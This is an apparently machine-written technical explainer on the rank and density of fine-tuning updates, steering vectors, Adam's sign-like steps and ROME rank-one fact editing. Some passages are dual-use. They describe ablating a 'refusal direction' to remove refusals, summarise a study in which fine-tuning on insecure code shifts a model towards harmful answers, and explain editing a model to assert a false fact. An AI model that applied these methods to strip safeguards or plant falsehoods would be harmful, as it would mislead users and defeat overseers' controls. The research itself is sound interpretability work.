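# Dense low-rank fine-tuning updates that act on a single feature direction

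## What "dense", "low-rank" and "single direction" mean

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large general body of data. A developer might train a language model on a smaller set of examples so that it answers legal questions or declines certain requests. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. A large model has billions of weights, and fine-tuning can alter nearly all of them even when the model's behaviour changes only narrowly. A change to every entry in a table of numbers can still be simple enough to amount to a single operation, in a sense that elementary linear algebra makes exact. Whether real fine-tunes are like this is a partly open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "single" means.

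The networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Much of its computation is multiplying such vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular table of weights that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input, with the weights taken from one row of W. The vectors computed while the model processes a text are its activations. They vary with the text, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends.

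The activations that matter most here are those in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running total shared by a transformer's layers. At each token position, the stream starts as a vector for the token. Attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately, take their input from the stream through weight matrices and add their output back to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, the stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

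A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space may represent a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it. If the structure is a straight line, it is a feature direction. Projecting an activation onto that line measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction strengthens or weakens the feature.

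The idea that models represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support. But as Lee and colleagues point out, each result holds for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset, and may not carry over to another. So a direction for refusal, for example, needs to be established separately in each model.

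A steering vector is a fixed vector that one adds to the activations while the model runs, to apply a feature direction without changing the weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes the vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Later methods average the difference over many pairs of examples. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the same vector can affect the text differently each time, because its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on what the remaining layers do with the sum.

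### Density and rank

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Two properties of this update are easy to confuse.

An update ΔW is dense if most of its entries are nonzero, and sparse if most are zero. Some reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers, produces comparatively sparse updates. For an input x, the update shifts the output by ΔW x. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions that these shifts cover across all possible inputs. If the rank is one, every shift lies along the same line.

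Any rank-one update has the form b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors and the entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th number in b and the j-th number in a. Take b = (1, 2, −1) and a = (2, 1, 1). Then

```
           2    1    1
b aᵀ  =    4    2    2
          −2   −1   −1
```

All nine entries are nonzero, so the 3 by 3 update is fully dense, but each row is a multiple of a and each column is a multiple of b. The update multiplies the input by a, entry by entry, sums the results, and adds b times that sum to the output. The input (1, 0, 1) gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the output moves by 3b, which is (3, 6, −3). The input (1, −1, −1) gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the output does not move, as with every input at right angles to a. The update can only shift the output along b or in the opposite direction. We can call a the read direction, since it sets how strongly an input triggers the update,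 and b the write direction.

Now compare an update that adds 1 to each of the three diagonal entries and leaves the other six alone. It is sparser, yet it shifts each input by a copy of the input itself, which may point anywhere. Its rank is three, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. Neither property fixes the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | Rank one | Rank three |
|---|---|---|
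| All nine entries change | b aᵀ, as above | 2 on the diagonal, 1 everywhere else |
| Few entries change | a single entry | 1 on the diagonal, 0 everywhere else |

The number of nonzero entries in b aᵀ is the number of nonzero entries in b times the number in a. A rank-one update is therefore completely dense when neither vector contains an exact zero. Trained vectors rarely contain one, so we should expect a rank-one update to be dense, and its density is not evidence that it is complex.

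Density also deserves less weight than rank because, on the side of an update that faces the residual stream, it depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate its coordinates, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation preserves an update's rank but can turn zeros into nonzero entries. For example, an update that writes along (1, 0, 0) affects one row of the matrix, but if the coordinates are rotated so that the same direction becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), it affects two. This does not apply inside an MLP layer, where, as Barez and colleagues explain, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The individual axes there are meaningful, and a pattern of zeros across them might be too.

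### The scale in a real model

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-one update to it takes 8,192 numbers, 4,096 each for the read and write directions. Training those numbers changes all the weights in the matrix, roughly 2,000 for each trained number.

The most popular method of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters uses low-rank updates. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank adapter, which freezes the original matrix and trains only an update of the form BA. If the original matrix is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, so the rank of BA cannot exceed r, which the developer picks in advance. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, BA can be added to the original matrix, leaving a single matrix of the same shape. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one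 or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288, though they adapted only the attention layers. Adapting more matrices means training more parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for a rank-one adapter on Llama 3 8B at about three million.

An adapter has low rank because the method imposes it. Hu and colleagues found that this tight limit reduces performance only slightly on the tasks they tried. Their result doesn't show that full fine-tuning, which can use any rank, also produces a low-rank update. That can be checked with the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, each with its own read direction, write direction and strength. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) applies it to trained adapters in order to hold the directions fixed and adjust only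 the strengths. An update from full fine-tuning will nearly always have some strength in every piece, so its rank in the strict sense is high. When researchers call such an update low-rank, they mean that a few pieces account for most of it, which is a matter of degree.

### Three claims

The claim that a fine-tune "acts on a single direction" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the update has low rank, which one can check from the weights without running the model. A stronger claim is that the update moves the activations along one direction. The strongest is that this direction corresponds to one behaviour.

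Low-rank weight updates do not guarantee that activations shift along a single direction, because a model has many matrices. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct using a thousand worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapter recovered between 73 and 90 per cent of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks. It had rank one in every matrix, but it covered seven matrices in each layer, so it consisted of 448 components, each with its own read and write directions. Many of those components write to vectors inside a layer and not to the residual stream. Their shifts then pass through nonlinear steps, so the resulting change in the stream need not lie along a line. An update of higher rank may also move activations along nearly one direction in practice,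 if the inputs the model receives trigger only one of its components.

A single direction also does not guarantee a single behaviour. Ward and colleagues used a language model to label what each component of their adapter responds to. One responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to the numbering of positions in molecules. But only 22 per cent of the components were rated clean and specific, and for many of the others the examples had nothing clear in common. A popular explanation of such mixtures is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the feature directions could not all be at right angles, and a push along one would also be a slight push along others. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis in large language models.

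### Testing for one direction and one behaviour

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a direction by removing that direction from the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this directional ablation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For a direction r of length one, it replaces each activation x with x − r(rᵀx), which removes only the part of x along r. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that direction. A second test adds the direction to activations where the behaviour would not normally occur, to see whether it appears. If the direction is enough to cause the behaviour but the model can also produce it another way, addition succeeds and removal fails. Even when both tests succeed, other structures may be involved, and Barez and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction that steers refusal fully captures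 how a model represents refusal.

Both tests damage the model to some extent, and damage alone can change behaviour. They therefore need matched random controls, which repeat the intervention with a random direction of equal size, or with an equal number of random directions. According to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), if deleting random directions hurts performance as much as deleting the chosen ones, there is no evidence that the model was using the chosen ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared removal methods and found that random deletion did more harm than an older targeted method in two cases out of three, though not with two more precise methods.

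In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared the effect of adding learned directions with that of adding random directions of equal length. Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that fitted the behaviour in two-choice questions. Over 109 settings, the average increase was 0.124 with the learned directions and 0.001 with the random ones.

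The contrast is not always this clean, and one random direction is too few to establish it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one, although the chosen direction shifted it far more. Random directions may also be too weak a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for a given task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale and no other exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was specific to meaningful directions in general and not to the one under test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*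 (2026) calls for both a null result from random directions and a shift in the opposite direction when steering with a contrasting concept.

Showing that a direction carries only one behaviour requires checking the model's other abilities. If removing a direction stops refusals and also ruins arithmetic, either the direction carried more than refusal or the intervention was too crude to tell. Stronger interventions can do more damage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength of fine-tuned weights, low-rank adapters and steering vectors, and with all three, a stronger push towards the target concept made the text less coherent and less useful. The result also depends on which abilities are checked. Raj selected settings that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, then tried them on two tests not used in the selection. Accuracy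 on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the models predict the next token, rose by 6.63 per cent.

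## Why one change in behaviour can alter every weight

Algebra explains why a rank-one update is usually dense, but not why training would produce an update that is rank-one or close to it. That depends partly on the form of the gradient and partly on the optimiser, which can make an update denser and more complex than the change in behaviour requires.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Take an update that changes a single weight in a 2 by 2 matrix, so that its read and write directions are both (1, 0). Now rotate the coordinates of the input and the output so that (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8):

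```
1   0          0.36   0.48
0   0    →     0.48   0.64
```

All four weights now change, but the second row is 4/3 times the first, so the rank is still one. In general, if R rotates the output coordinates and S rotates the input coordinates, ΔW becomes R ΔW Sᵀ, and b aᵀ becomes (Rb)(Sa)ᵀ. Rotations are reversible, so they cannot change the number of independent directions.

Nothing in the architecture makes a feature direction in the residual stream line up with the axes. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length one has entries of around 1/64. A rank-one update built from two such directions therefore spreads a single push of moderate strength across 16.8 million weights, changing each by around 1/4,096.

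An update that shifts the output only along b is dense only if both b and its read direction are dense. Each column of the update is a multiple of b, so any column that changes at all changes wherever b is nonzero, but most columns stay the same if the read direction has few nonzero entries. Changing one column out of 4,096 is enough to write along a fully dense b. The size of the shift then depends on one coordinate of the input, which is useful only if that coordinate means something by itself. In the output matrix of an MLP layer, each input coordinate is a neuron, and researchers dispute whether single neurons are meaningful units. Where the input comes from the residual stream, a read direction that picks out a feature will usually be dense too, and so will the update.

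### The gradient is a sum of rank-one pieces

Training adjusts weights according to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changes with each weight. For a linear layer y = Wx, the weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, at a rate equal to the j-th input. If δ is the error signal, meaning the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each output, the chain rule gives

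```
∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ,     so     ∂L/∂W = δ xᵀ
```

A single example yields a rank-one gradient δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this gradient, so x is the update's read direction and δ is its write direction. The step changes the output for another input x′ by −η(xᵀx′)δ, so it most affects inputs that resemble x.

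*Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) explains that the gradient for a batch of B examples is the average of B such products, so its rank is at most B. In a language model, each token contributes one product. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves that a text of n tokens gives a gradient of rank at most n, and lower if the inputs or the error signals are linearly dependent. This limit is uninformative for large batches. A thousand examples of 500 tokens supply half a million products, but a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096 anyway. The sum can stay close to rank one only if the products resemble each other.

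They can do so in two ways. If all examples share an error direction, the inputs add up inside the product. If they share an input direction, the error signals do. In the sums below, each product is written as (error signal)(input)ᵀ:

```
Shared error:   (1,2)(1,3)ᵀ + (1,2)(2,−1)ᵀ   =  (1,2)(3,2)ᵀ     rank one
Shared input:   (1,2)(1,3)ᵀ + (2,−1)(1,3)ᵀ   =  (3,1)(1,3)ᵀ     rank one

Neither:        (1,2)(1,3)ᵀ + (2,−1)(2,−1)ᵀ  =  5   1

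0   7            rank two
```

The last sum is the only one with a zero in it, and also the only one of rank two.

Real examples will share a direction only in part. Write δ̄ and x̄ for the average error signal and the average input over N tokens. Then

```
(1/N) Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ  =  δ̄ x̄ᵀ  +  (1/N) Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ
```

The first term has rank one and represents the average change required by the training data. The second, which can have high rank, measures how the required change varies with the input. The first term should be large when the dataset requires the same change everywhere, such as a more formal tone, and the second should be larger when different questions require different answers. This is only a rough guide, because δ is the error signal at one layer, and a change that looks uniform in the text may not be uniform there.

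Measurements suggest that the gradients in fine-tuning have more than one strong component, but only a few. *AGZO* (2026) found low-rank gradients and activations when fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. *DiaBlo* (2025) examined a randomly chosen layer of a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on school mathematics and found that the inputs to its matrices and the error signals had low rank. Both datasets are narrow, which makes low rank more likely.

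A low-rank gradient at one training step doesn't guarantee a low-rank total update, because the inputs and error signals change as the weights do. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) presents a theorem that all the updates stay within one small subspace when a deep linear network is trained on low-rank data. A deep linear network is a stack of matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so it makes low-rank fine-tuning updates plausible but doesn't prove that they occur.

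### What Adam does to the gradient

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. It then moves the weight in proportion to −m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, 2020). At the first step, after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g. The ratio is then very nearly 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign.

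Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.003 and another a gradient of 0.0000003. SGD would move the first weight 10,000 times as far as the second. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves the first by 0.0001 and the second by about 3 per cent less, so a weight that hardly affects the loss moves almost as far as one that affects it strongly. A weight moves noticeably less only if its gradient is comparable to ε or smaller, and it stays where it is only if its gradient is zero.

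If the gradient has rank one, the sign step has rank one too. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so

```
sign(b aᵀ) = sign(b) sign(a)ᵀ
```

For b = (1, 2, −1) and a = (2, 1, 1), the new write direction is (1, 1, −1) and the new read direction is (1, 1, 1). Each is about 19 degrees from the original. For random directions in a high-dimensional space, the angle is about 37 degrees, and for a direction that lies almost entirely along one axis, it approaches 90 degrees. The sign step also breaks rotational symmetry. If we rotate a model's coordinates and train it with SGD, we get the same update in rotated form, but with Adam we generally get a different update.

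For a sum of several products, taking signs can raise the rank. The matrix on the left is (1, 1, 1)(1, 3, 5)ᵀ + (0, −2, −4)(1, 1, 1)ᵀ, which has rank two:

```
 1    3    5           1    1    1
−1    1    3     →    −1    1    1
−3   −1    1          −1   −1    1
```

The matrix of signs on the right has rank three. The same staircase pattern has full rank at every size, so two tokens could in principle produce a full-rank first step. In *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) study the reverse problem of finding the lowest rank of any matrix with a given pattern of signs, which is called the pattern's sign rank. They show that the pattern with 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else has sign rank three at every size from four up, although the pattern itself has full rank.

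A strict count of rank exaggerates the effect, however, because most of the extra directions are weak. In the 3 by 3 staircase, the two strongest components of the singular value decomposition hold 8/9 of the total squared strength. In very large staircases they still hold about 81 per cent.

Gurung and Campbell observed this increase in rank in a small image classifier. After one step, the rank of SGD's update was within the limit set by the batch size, while the rank of Adam's was high at every batch size they tried. By the end of training both updates were close to full rank, and SGD with batches of 16 got there within a few steps. The network was trained from scratch, which probably takes more varied changes than fine-tuning does, and rank counts weak directions as well as strong ones.

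In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, leaving all its weights free to change. AdamW changed 8.7 per cent of the weights and SGD about 0.01 per cent. The effective rank of the update, based on how many singular values account for 99 per cent of its squared strength, was 88.5 with AdamW and 26.1 with SGD. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's division by √v but doesn't average the gradient, gave an effective rank of 85.0. SGD with averaging but without the division gave 25.9. The division therefore makes the update denser and raises its rank.

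Even AdamW left most weights unchanged in this experiment, which seems to contradict the claim that Adam moves every weight. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to rounding. In the 16-bit format they used, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a smaller change can disappear when the weight is stored. They conjecture that Adam's division enlarges small changes enough for more of them to survive rounding. The models trained with SGD performed as well as those trained with AdamW, averaging 55.8 on six benchmarks against 55.6 at the shorter of two response limits. Most of AdamW's changes were therefore unnecessary for the improvement in this setting, and the density of an update may reflect the optimiser more than the behaviour.

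After the first step, Adam's update is no longer exactly the sign of the gradient times the learning rate. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) argues that sign descent with smoothing still describes Adam better than the natural-gradient theory that others have used. Smoothing helps the consistent part of the gradient dominate the total change over many steps. With the usual setting, which keeps 90 per cent of the old average at each step, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign keeps moving by the full learning rate. A weight whose gradient alternates between two opposite values moves back and forth by only about 5 per cent of that.

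Some of the sign pattern may survive training. *How Does Adaptive Optimization Impact Local Neural Network Geometry?* (2022) looked for it in 12 layers of a translation model, all with approximately low-rank trained weights. In 10 of them, the main write direction had more evenly sized entries after training with Adam than with SGD, as we would expect from sign-like steps. The same was true of the main read direction in only 6 of the 12, no better than chance.

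The first step can also predict which questions' answers will shift most later in training, but mostly because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took minus the sign of the gradient on a dataset of insecure code and computed how far this step would shift Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards harmful answers to unrelated questions. Across questions, the predicted shift had a correlation of between 0.77 and 0.80 with the shift measured at checkpoints up to step 375. A first step on harmless chat pointed towards the harmful answers slightly more than one on insecure code did.

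With a low-rank adapter, Adam takes the signs of the gradients for the factors B and A separately, so the sign step cannot raise the rank of the update above the adapter's rank. Only B changes at the first step, because B starts at zero and the gradient for A is proportional to B.

### When a weight update amounts to a steering vector

An update b aᵀ adds b(aᵀx) to the output of its matrix, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector for every input. Xu and colleagues write both as changes to a layer of the form Wx + c, where c is a constant vector called the bias. Fine-tuning W adds ΔW x to the output, and steering changes c. A rank-one update is equivalent to steering if aᵀx is the same for all inputs. If aᵀx takes the values 9, 10 and 11, the constant vector 10b differs from what the update adds by at most b. If the values are −10, 0 and 10, their average is zero, so no constant vector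 gives a lower squared error than adding nothing.

The first case seems likely when the average term δ̄ x̄ᵀ dominates the gradient. The read direction is then the average training input, so inputs that resemble the training data will all have similar products with it. On an unfamiliar input, the product may be close to zero. The fine-tuned model then behaves much like the original, whereas adding a constant vector would still cause a shift of the same size.

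In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe adapters for which the factor aᵀx does matter. They trained rank-4 adapters to classify each token of a summary as correct or corrupted, then discarded the classifier and kept the adapters, and the resulting models wrote more faithful summaries. In their analysis, the read directions separate correct tokens from corrupted ones, and the write directions push activations towards or away from factual text. A constant vector would push both kinds of token the same way. Scaling up the write directions' contribution made the summaries more factual, which supports this account.

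Most of the matrices in a model sit inside a layer, so their effect on the residual stream also depends on nonlinear steps. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked this out for the gated MLP that most current language models use. It has three matrices:

```
MLP(h) = W_d m,   where   m = φ(g) ⊙ u,   g = W_g h,   u = W_u h
```

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and φ′ is its slope. For small changes, adding a vector s to the input h shifts the output by approximately

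```
W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g s)  +  φ(g) ⊙ (W_u s) ]
```

and fine-tuning all three matrices shifts it by approximately

```
(ΔW_d) m  +  W_d [ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h)  +  φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]
```

Both formulas omit terms that shrink with the square of the change. The steering formula has W_g s in place of ΔW_g h and W_u s in place of ΔW_u h, but the brackets otherwise have the same form. The term (ΔW_d) m comes from the change to the output matrix and has no counterpart when steering happens before the MLP.

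Suppose the input h and all three weights are single numbers, each weight is 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, so that a positive h gives h². Raising W_d to 1.1 changes the output from 4 to 4.4 for h = 2, and from 1 to 1.1 for h = 1. Shifting the input by s gives the same outputs if s is about 0.1 for h = 2 and 0.05 for h = 1. With h = 2 and s = 0.1, the exact output is 4.41, and the extra 0.01 is the squared term that the formula omits. So steering before the MLP can often imitate the missing term, but only with a different vector for each input.

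Adila and colleagues conclude that steering should happen after the MLP, where a vector can directly replace (ΔW_d) m. They steer even later, after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream, because in a small Llama model that output made up only 40 to 70 per cent of the stream's magnitude there. Adding the exact difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at that point would reproduce the fine-tuned model perfectly. But this is true of any fine-tune, because the difference can be a different vector for each token, so it is informative only when something simple can replace the difference.

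Their experiments directly test how much the factor aᵀx contributes. At every layer, they trained either one constant vector or a rank-one adapter, which adds b(aᵀh) to the stream. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, across six reasoning and reading benchmarks.

| Model | Constant vectors | Rank-one adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
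| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Constant vectors came surprisingly close, and the input-dependent factor helped in three of the four models. The benefit varied widely by task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Gemma lost 9.1 points with constant vectors and only 0.2 with rank-one adapters. On a test of pronoun resolution, the 1B Llama model scored 5.6 points higher with constant vectors. The adapters also had nearly twice as many trainable parameters, which may account for some of their advantage.

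### How large the error can be

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a trained adapter and derive limits on what a constant vector loses. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. For one adapter, the activation h at a given layer for an input x is

```
h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s J(x) + r
```

where J(x) is the rate at which h changes with s, measured at s = 0. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder r is no longer than s²/2 times a sum over the entries of h, in which each entry contributes its largest second derivative between 0 and s. If the activation responds to the adapter almost in a straight line, r is small.

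J(x) still depends on the input, so a second approximation replaces it with its average J̄ over M inputs. Of all constant vectors, the average has the smallest mean squared error, and this error has a limit as well:

```
(1/M) Σ ‖J(xₘ) − J̄‖²  ≤  L²Q²/2
```

L is the largest distance between any two of the inputs, and Q is a limit on how fast J changes as the input changes. The proof is that the mean squared distance from an average is half the mean squared distance between pairs, and no two values of J can differ by more than QL.

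For a single matrix with a rank-one update, we can compute both errors exactly. The output is linear in s, so r is zero. J(x) is b(aᵀx), so the averaging error is the squared length of b times the variance of aᵀx. The inputs affect this error only through their spread along a, but the general limit uses their distance in all directions, so it can be far too pessimistic. The limits also apply only to activations at one layer, so they do not guarantee that a behaviour survives. At full strength, the second derivatives may not be small. Adila and colleagues also warn that their equivalence is local and may fail for large changes.

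Kunda and colleagues tested the approximation on three writing styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points, and archaic language. They trained a rank-8 adapter for each style, then compared the adapters with the averaged vectors derived from them, added at all layers. Classifiers judged how often the answers had a requested style, both when the researchers requested it alone and when they requested it with others. Each cell gives the percentage for the adapters, then for the vectors.

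| Style | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 82.8 / 69.8 | 77.5 / 0.3 | 62.3 / 0.3 |
| Bullet points | 98.5 / 89.2 | 91.2 / 64.1 | 93.2 / 55.9 |
| Archaic language | 87.0 / 70.2 | 61.3 / 33.4 | 50.0 / 45.0 |

The vectors preserved most of the effect in Qwen but lost almost all the analogies in the other two models. An analogy has to suit its topic, so it may need a different vector for each prompt, whereas bullet points may not. This doesn't explain why Qwen kept its analogies. Averaging within a layer also isn't the only source of error. In Mistral, a vector at one well-chosen layer produced analogies 17.1 per cent of the time, far more often than vectors at all layers did.

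### Functions that only one method can express

Weight updates and steering often learn similar directions when both are trainable. Adila and colleagues trained them together in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the two shifts had high cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in much the same direction. The outer-product gradient helps explain this. Early in training, both updates are sums of the same error signals multiplied by different inputs.

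The two methods are still not interchangeable, and Adila and colleagues prove it for a simplified layer that outputs x + W F(x). Here x is the part of the stream that passes through unchanged, F(x) is the vector of features inside the MLP, and W is the MLP's output matrix. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW and leaves F alone. Steering multiplies the whole output by I + S, where I is the identity matrix, so the shift is a linear function of the activation. The possible outputs are

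```
Fine-tuning:   x + (W + ΔW) F(x)
Steering:      (I + S) x + (I + S) W F(x)
Both:          (I + S) x + (I + S)(W + ΔW) F(x)
```

Fine-tuning cannot alter the first term unless some of the features in F are linear in x. Steering multiplies both terms by the same matrix. Suppose the desired output is Ax + B F(x), where A is invertible, as almost every square matrix is. Choosing S = A − I makes the first term Ax. Choosing ΔW = A⁻¹B − W then makes the second term A A⁻¹B F(x), which is B F(x). The published proof mistakenly inverts A − I instead of A in this step, but the error does not affect the conclusion. Together, the two methods can produce almost any output of the form Ax + B F(x), which neither can do alone.

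For example, let x be a single number, let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1. The original layer, x + WF(x), turns −1 into −1 and 1 into 2. Suppose we want −3 and 4 instead. Fine-tuning W can't change the first output, because F(−1) is zero. Multiplying the output by a fixed number also fails, because the first output needs a factor of 3 and the second a factor of 2. Setting W to 1/3 and multiplying the output by 3 gives both targets. Adding a constant steering vector alone fails, because it leaves the two outputs 3 apart and we need them 7 apart. But even this simplest form of steering can change the output for −1, which fine-tuning W cannot.

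The proof depends on holding F fixed. Fine-tuning a whole transformer also changes the matrices that produce F(x) and the layers before them, which might allow it to reach the missing functions.

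## Changing one fact with a rank-one edit

Researchers can also calculate a rank-one update with a formula instead of training one. The formula fixes the rank in advance, so the only open question is whether the edit works. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known such formula, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a language model.

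Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object, for example with "Paris". The model should then give the new answer to any phrasing of the question, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same.

### Choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose which matrix to edit using a method they call causal tracing. They ran a model on a factual prompt and recorded its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation to see how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

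They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They placed their edits in the MLP at layer 18.

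### Keys and values

An MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has two matrices. The first turns a vector of 1,600 numbers from the residual stream into 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron, and a nonlinear function turns these into the neurons' activations. ROME edits only the second matrix, W, which turns the 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers that the layer adds to the stream.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. Its input is a key k, and its output Wk is the value stored under that key. An edit stores a new value v* under k*, the key for the chosen subject. The edit has three steps.

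1. To find k*, they run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name and average the 6,400 neuron activations at its last token. The random texts make the key less dependent on context. Without them, ROME's overall score on their main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
2. To find v*, they replace the MLP's output at that token with a vector of 1,600 adjustable numbers. They adjust it by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to make the new object the likely answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. No weights change during this step.
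3. They calculate the new matrix W′, which must turn k* into v* exactly while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

### Why the solution has rank one

Many matrices turn k* into v*, so the third step needs a measure of disturbance. *CoRect* (2026) states it as the average squared change in the output over the keys that occur in ordinary text:

```
minimise  average of ‖ΔW k‖²     subject to  ΔW k* = v* − W k*
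```

The average depends on the keys only through the matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are sampled keys. The entry of C in row i and column j is large if neurons i and j are often strongly active together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

The constraint consists of 1,600 equations, one for each output number. The standard method for such problems assigns each equation a multiplier, and Λ is the vector of these multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

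```
ΔW C = Λ k*ᵀ,     so     ΔW = Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
```

The second step uses the fact that C is symmetric and assumes that it has an inverse. Substituting this into the constraint gives Λ and the new matrix:

```
Λ  = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)
W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
```

The denominator is a single number, so the write direction Λ points from the old value to the new one. The read direction is C⁻¹k*. The update has rank one because the edit constrains the output for only one key. Any other solution, including any of higher rank, equals this one plus a matrix D with Dk* = 0, and D increases the average disturbance without helping to meet the constraint.

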